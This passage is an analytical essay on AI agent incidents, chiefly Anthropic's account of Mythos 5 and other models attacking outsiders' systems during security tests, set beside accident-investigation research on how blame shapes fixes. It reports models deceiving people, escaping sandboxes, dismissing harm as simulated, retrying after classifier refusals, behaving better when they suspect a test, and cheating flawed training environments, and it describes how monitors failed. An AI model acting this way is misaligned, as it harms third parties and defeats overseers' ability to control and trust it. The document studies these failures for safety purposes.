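Anthropic also replayed the incidents with other Claude models in place of the ones that had caused them, which is about as close as anyone can come to testing whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays of the point where it had committed to publishing. The other models held back more often, from just over half the time to every time. This is good evidence that Mythos 5's judgment was partly at fault.

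The situation in the research model's transcript misled more models, though not all of them. At the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, several models, including the newer Opus 5, almost never held back, but the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back in about 85 per cent of replays. These tests are a poor guide to what each model would have done from the start, because they covered a single turn and began with another model's actions already in the transcript.

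Anthropic therefore built a complete simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and ran it 150 times. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It also gave the models ordinary technical tasks that they could not finish without probing or leaving their sandbox, the closed environment where a test runs. Järviniemi and colleagues separately tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios that resembled AISI's incident, recording how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table gives the results for Claude models that appeared in Anthropic's tests.

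| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

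Mythos 5 stands out in both security tests but not in the sandbox tasks, where Anthropic describes it as the worst model although its own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher. The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's exercise they did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These results only partly support the July suggestion that more advanced models might behave more appropriately. The problem also extends beyond Claude, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of its runs in AISI's scenarios.

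Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates or the ranking of the models. Another AI model ran each exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often agents doing real work face an impossible task with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 also always treated something as fake when it did serious harm. In about a quarter of those runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

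Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested in September that changes in training were responsible. This has some support, because a version of Mythos 5 that received more alignment training showed less biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues do not rule this out, but they think the newer models may simply be better at spotting a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

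These suspicions seem to have the opposite effect to thinking that the internet is simulated. Models are more willing to attack targets they think are fake, but tend to behave well when they suspect that somebody is assessing their conduct. A low rate of attacks in a simulation may therefore mean that a model is careful, or that it has recognised the purpose of the test. Telling these apart would require a test that newer models don't recognise, and AISI is still working on making its simulations more realistic.

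### Was the test supplier the main problem?

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from one supplier, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Some coverage of the September account emphasized this. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web reported that the cause was not a model deciding to break out, and quoted the passage about the misconfiguration. In *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, noze described each condition the tests had in common as a design decision.

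A good argument for blaming the supplier is that four models, which Anthropic had trained at different times and in different ways, all attacked outsiders during the same supplier's exercises. Several nurses making the same mistake was likewise a reason to suspect the ward. Proper isolation would have protected every victim without anyone having to understand what the models believed, and it would have protected them from later models too.

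But Anthropic was responsible for much of the faulty design. According to its July account, the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic supplied the prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to look, and its harness stopped Opus 4.6 from quitting. AISI's incident also counts against the supplier theory, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders there even though AISI had opened the connection on purpose. In the replays, models behaved very differently from the same point in the same transcript, which a fault by the supplier cannot explain.

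In September, Anthropic described the configuration error as the "proximate cause" and said that it had exposed a second failure in the models. Without the open connection, these tests would have had no victims, but Mythos 5's bias would still have mattered in any other setting where the model could reach real people. A more careful model would probably have left fewer victims, even with the connection open.

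Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which built the models, helped design the tests and chose the replays. It also relied on AI models to classify most of the results, and says it could not check all of them by hand. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can examine it, and AISI's separate investigation reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, on broader terms than OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents yet, and its other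 recent work on Anthropic does not supply them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

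## What gets fixed when the agent is blamed, and what when its deployment is?

Anthropic's two accounts of the break-ins call for different fixes. If the fault lay mainly in the test set-up, closing the internet connection and correcting the prompt would deal with most of it. If the models also reasoned badly, Anthropic has to change how it trains and tests them. Supporters of the new view claim more generally that the explanation an organisation accepts influences what it fixes. *Safer Systems*, an article on the legacy of safety training, gives a historical example. In the 1970s, people mostly attributed accidents to uncontrolled releases of energy, so they tried to stop dangerous energy from building up. From the 1980s, they increasingly attributed them to what workers did or failed to do, which made training an obvious remedy.

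### One accident, three reports

In September 2017, a fitter on a construction site in London knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 metres through a gap in the scaffolding and landed about three metres from another crew, but injured nobody. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae used this accident in *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) to test whether the style of a report affects the remedies its readers propose. They gave 93 staff from three construction companies one of three reports, 31 readers per report, and asked each reader for three preventive or corrective actions.

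The first report was a real one from the site, with the names changed. It described the accident as a single sequence of events and emphasised what the fitters had not done. Their own risk assessment called for tool lanyards, and mats to catch anything they dropped, but they had used neither. The second report analysed the strengths and weaknesses of the whole job, including the briefing, the equipment and the work area. The third presented the accident through the accounts of the people involved and listed the constraints they described.

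Readers of the first report aimed 28 per cent of their proposals at the people involved, mostly through training or reminders. The figure was 8 per cent for the second report and 5 per cent for the third. Four proposals, all from readers of the first report, called for punishment, including the immediate dismissal of the crew.

The difference is large, but the wording may not have caused it. Heraghty wrote the second and third reports and included facts missing from the first. For example, one reader of the third report noted that both fitters expected the risk-assessment form to be used against them if anything went wrong. Learning this is a good reason to propose a different remedy, whatever the report's style. The researchers reply that style and content go together, because an author who wants a single clear sequence will leave such facts out. The statistics are also weaker than they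 look, because the 295 proposals analysed came from only 93 people, and two readers could have made all four calls for punishment.

Even among readers of the first report, 72 per cent of proposals were for changes to something other than the people involved, such as supplying the right size of wrench. A report that focuses on error seems to make remedies aimed at people more likely, but not inevitable. These readers also had no budget or lawsuit to worry about.

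It is less clear how often official investigators write reports of the first kind. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites Richard Holden's 2009 analysis of US aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006. Holden found that investigators attributed 96 per cent of the accidents largely to the flight crew, and reported people as the only cause in 81 per cent.

Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, came to a very different conclusion. Working separately, they classified the causes given in 114 full major-accident reports that the National Transportation Safety Board adopted between 1996 and 2004. Depending on who classified them, 77 or 83 per cent of the reports cited a company or regulator, and 59 or 67 per cent cited an individual. Slightly more of the 30 aviation reports cited an individual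 than an organisation, but only nine cited an individual without also citing an organisation.

The analyses may disagree partly because they counted different things. Holloway and Johnson included contributing factors as well as probable causes. In the road accidents they studied, human error made up nearly half of the probable causes but only about a fifth of the contributing factors. Someone who reads only the probable causes will therefore see a much larger share of human error than someone who also reads the contributing factors. Neither count shows what airlines or regulators changed afterwards.

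### What each remedy assumes about the agent

A company whose agent has caused harm can choose among several remedies, and their effects depend on whether the agent was confused or knowingly overrode a limit.

| What the company changes | If the agent was confused | If the agent knowingly overrode a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They can supply the missing fact or rule | The agent already had the rule, so repeating it may add little |
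| Training | It can teach the agent to check its assumptions | It can reduce the agent's willingness to override limits, but may teach it to hide that willingness |
| Permissions and isolation | They limit the damage | They limit the damage unless the agent finds another credential or a way out |
| Approval steps | A person can correct the mistake | The agent may look for a route that needs no approval |
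| Monitoring | It can catch the mistake, in time if the monitor can block actions | The agent may avoid or mislead the monitor |

New instructions can help a confused agent a lot, but their wording matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out the company's response to the incidents, asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". If somebody accidentally leaves a connection open, the statement becomes false and gives the agent no guidance, while the order still applies. An order also makes the agent's conduct easier to judge afterwards, because a false belief about the network would no longer explain why it went online.

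Restricting an agent's permissions and isolating it is the safest first fix when nobody knows why it acted as it did, but the restrictions and isolation have to be strong enough for that agent. PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file, and OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

An agent's response to a refusal can help show what kind of problem a company has. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a separate classifier checks the agent's proposed actions and can refuse them. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user. Anthropic ran this classifier on the transcripts of three of its incidents. It would have refused 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's actions, and in a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally responded to refusals by ending its attack on the real company. It would have refused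 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. It would have refused only 7 per cent of the research model's actions, possibly because that attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

Anthropic thinks auto mode would still have stopped Mythos 5, whose attempts to get around the refusals were fairly simple. Its persistence doesn't prove that it knew it was crossing a limit, since an agent that believes it is in a hacking exercise may treat a refusal as another obstacle in the exercise. But a company that assumed Mythos 5 was merely confused would have expected one refusal to stop it.

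Human approval works only if the person looks closely. TechTarget reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. An analyst told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster were giving AI "a bit too much latitude". If a company adds an approval step but gives no one time to do it, it has mainly put another person at the sharp end.

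A monitor can fail too, as when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that nothing was wrong. The company has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But its designers already knew about that behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch new kinds of failure.

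### What the companies changed

After Lemkin lost his database, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised better rollbacks and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the older interface that PocketOS's agent had used. These changes protect customers' data without making the agents more careful.

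Amazon's response is harder to reconcile with the claim that explanations influence remedies. Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" and names one, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, whereas its label of "user error" might have led us to expect retraining or discipline for the user. Peer review is a check on engineers, so it partly fits the label, but it could stop a bad deletion whether an engineer or Kiro had proposed it. An outside engineer, Kyler Middleton, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. Amazon's statement mentions no change to Kiro, as we would expect from a company that had ruled out "AI error".

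Anthropic changed both the tests and the model's training. It paused security tests of unreleased models by outside testers until the testers agreed to new practices. They must now isolate the test environment by default, verify the isolation before every test, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor the run live. Anthropic also wants them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often go out of bounds when a task is impossible. For its own models, it paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, expanded its alignment training, and added new tests before release, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

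The order of these changes gives the new view some support. Anthropic worked on containment first, when it considered the incidents mainly operational, and added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness as its explanation changed. But it had begun other training reforms in the spring, before it knew about the incidents.

The fix a company chooses may depend as much on what it controls as on what it believes went wrong. Railway could not retrain Claude, and Crane could not change how Railway deleted volumes. Anthropic, which trains the model and writes many of the prompts, had more remedies to choose from. An explanation of the failure probably has the most influence on a company with several options, because a company that can change only one part of the system has little choice of remedy, whatever the investigation finds.

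### The training decision behind Mythos 5's judgment

Anthropic traced Mythos 5's poor judgment to a choice the company had made in training. Models learn partly by practising in training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward good results. Anthropic has built some of these to teach a model its limits. For example, it makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

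Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these alignment environments and one without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic had weak evidence that the alignment environments made models lazy and very little evidence that they helped. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the company released it. At the time, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in its tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

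Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out these environments was a mistake, and no longer thinks they did much to make models lazy. It also took a copy of the model saved midway through training, continued training it with more alignment environments, and scored the versions for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra environments about 2.8.

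This is good evidence that such training improves the kind of judgment that failed. But it does not show how the rejected first version would have scored, because Anthropic had added more alignment environments since the decision.

The decision looks like a second story behind the judgment. The people who made it had limited knowledge, and their tests were too noisy to settle it. They also had to choose between a model that keeps working and one that may give up too soon. Their choice made sense to them, and calling it a mistake is partly hindsight. Whether it was reasonable depends on how much weight they should have given to a small warning about an unusually capable model. Staff preferences were a poor guide to this, because people who try a model on everyday work soon notice if it gives up too early but are unlikely to find out what it would do to a stranger's computer.

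This second story could easily turn into another first story, in which Anthropic simply chose convenience over safety. In *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, Dekker (2011) complains that "systems thinking" often means finding broken parts further from the accident in space and time. The missing environments could become one of those broken parts, although Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

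Anthropic's investigation also points to other conditions. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Some of these tasks were faulty and could not be solved in the way their designers intended. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

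The people who checked the environments were also under pressure. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults, including tasks a model could cheat on. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

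Anthropic tested what such faults can do by training a version of Opus 4.8 on environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did. But cheating in training does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since Mythos 5 was one of the eight. It also excused bad behaviour as simulated less often as training went on, which we would not expect if the training had consistently rewarded that excuse.

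Investigators can trace a model's judgment back to its training in a way they can't with a pilot's. Nobody can send a pilot back to flight school, change one course and compare the two careers, but Anthropic could do something close to this with its saved copy of Mythos 5. The result explains some of the model's bad judgment without excusing it, since the released version still reasoned badly and needed to be fixed.

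### Who gains from each explanation

Amazon's and Anthropic's first explanations protected products they sell. A customer who says the model went rogue draws attention away from the token left in a file. In August, Anthropic wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the first three incidents, because they took place in a third party's environment. But in the same document it conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

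The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the operators at Three Mile Island.

The engineer in the Kiro incident may be another crumple zone, depending on how much control he or she had. An engineer who read and approved the deletion was more than that, but one who let Kiro work unattended with permissions that someone else had misconfigured fits Elish's description well. Logs can make this kind of blame look better supported than it is. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on errors caused by bad design, points out that if a device mishandles a user's attempt to correct an entry, its log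 may record the result as what the user asked for. An agent working with an engineer's credentials could similarly log a deletion under the engineer's name.

An agent can also serve as a crumple zone. It has no lawyer and no career to protect, and it will often admit fault when asked. A company that blames "the AI" for deleting its data may never have to explain who gave the AI access to that data.

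In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see the same problem across much of AI safety. They argue that attempts to make AI safe by aligning models, adding filters or asking users to watch for problems often end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and consumers. In their view, safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, including its organisations and their incentives, so good test results for a model cannot show that the system is safe. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe on the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently on the new aircraft in ways Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

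Mythos 5's release supports part of this argument. The model had passed Anthropic's alignment tests, but none of those tests included an exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss questions about risk "from AI" as a distraction from the wider system. When Anthropic replayed its incidents with other models, some held back far more often than Mythos 5 did, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

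An explanation that suits the company giving it may still be true. Amazon was right that the permissions were too broad, and Anthropic was right that its contractor's environment was open to the internet. We have more reason to trust a company when it admits something that could drive customers away, as Anthropic did when it disclosed why it had released the second version of Mythos 5.

### Can a systemic explanation let everyone off?

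When an accident has many causes spread across several organisations, each organisation can point out that the others could have prevented it. BP's analysis of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill described a series of defences that had all failed. Dekker and colleagues note that others saw this as an attempt to divert liability onto the many participants in building the well and the rig. A company whose agent deletes a database can likewise obscure its own decision to deploy the agent by listing the prompt, the scaffold, the token and the backups as causes.

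Too much attention to systems may also discourage the people closest to the work. A review of a James Reason book in AeroSafety World (2009) reports his conclusion that explanations based only on people and explanations based only on systems are both inadequate. According to the review, virtually ignoring the human contribution can produce "learned helplessness", the feeling among staff that nothing they do will make a difference. Reason wanted people with little power over the system to learn to spot its traps instead of waiting for someone else to remove them.

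A similar problem can arise with agents, although it affects the developer more than the model. If everyone trusts the sandbox, nobody has a pressing reason to teach the model to stop when the sandbox fails. Anthropic says Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of defence fail.

Supporters of the new view reply that they want a different kind of accountability. Heraghty and colleagues recommend restorative measures, which address the harm people have suffered and its causes. They want investigators to ask what was responsible instead of who. That wording invites the objection they are answering, since a badly designed token cannot compensate anyone or promise to do better.

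Kroll and colleagues offer a stronger reply by calling for organisations to make responsibilities for safety traceable. If somebody is answerable for each condition that contributed to an accident, a systemic explanation holds more people responsible, and none of them can meet their own responsibility by pointing to somebody else's. In the PocketOS case, Crane's company would answer for leaving the token where the agent could find it, and Railway for deleting the volume without a delay. Cursor would answer for guardrails that did not stop the agent, and Anthropic for a model that guessed when it could have checked.

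Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 decision partly meets this standard. The company has described the choice, the evidence it had and what it now thinks was wrong, and has notified everyone affected by the break-ins. It also says it will not accept this sort of compromise when it trains more powerful models. But Anthropic itself made the decision, judged it and wrote the promise, and customers cannot check whether it keeps that promise the next time its staff prefer the less cautious version.
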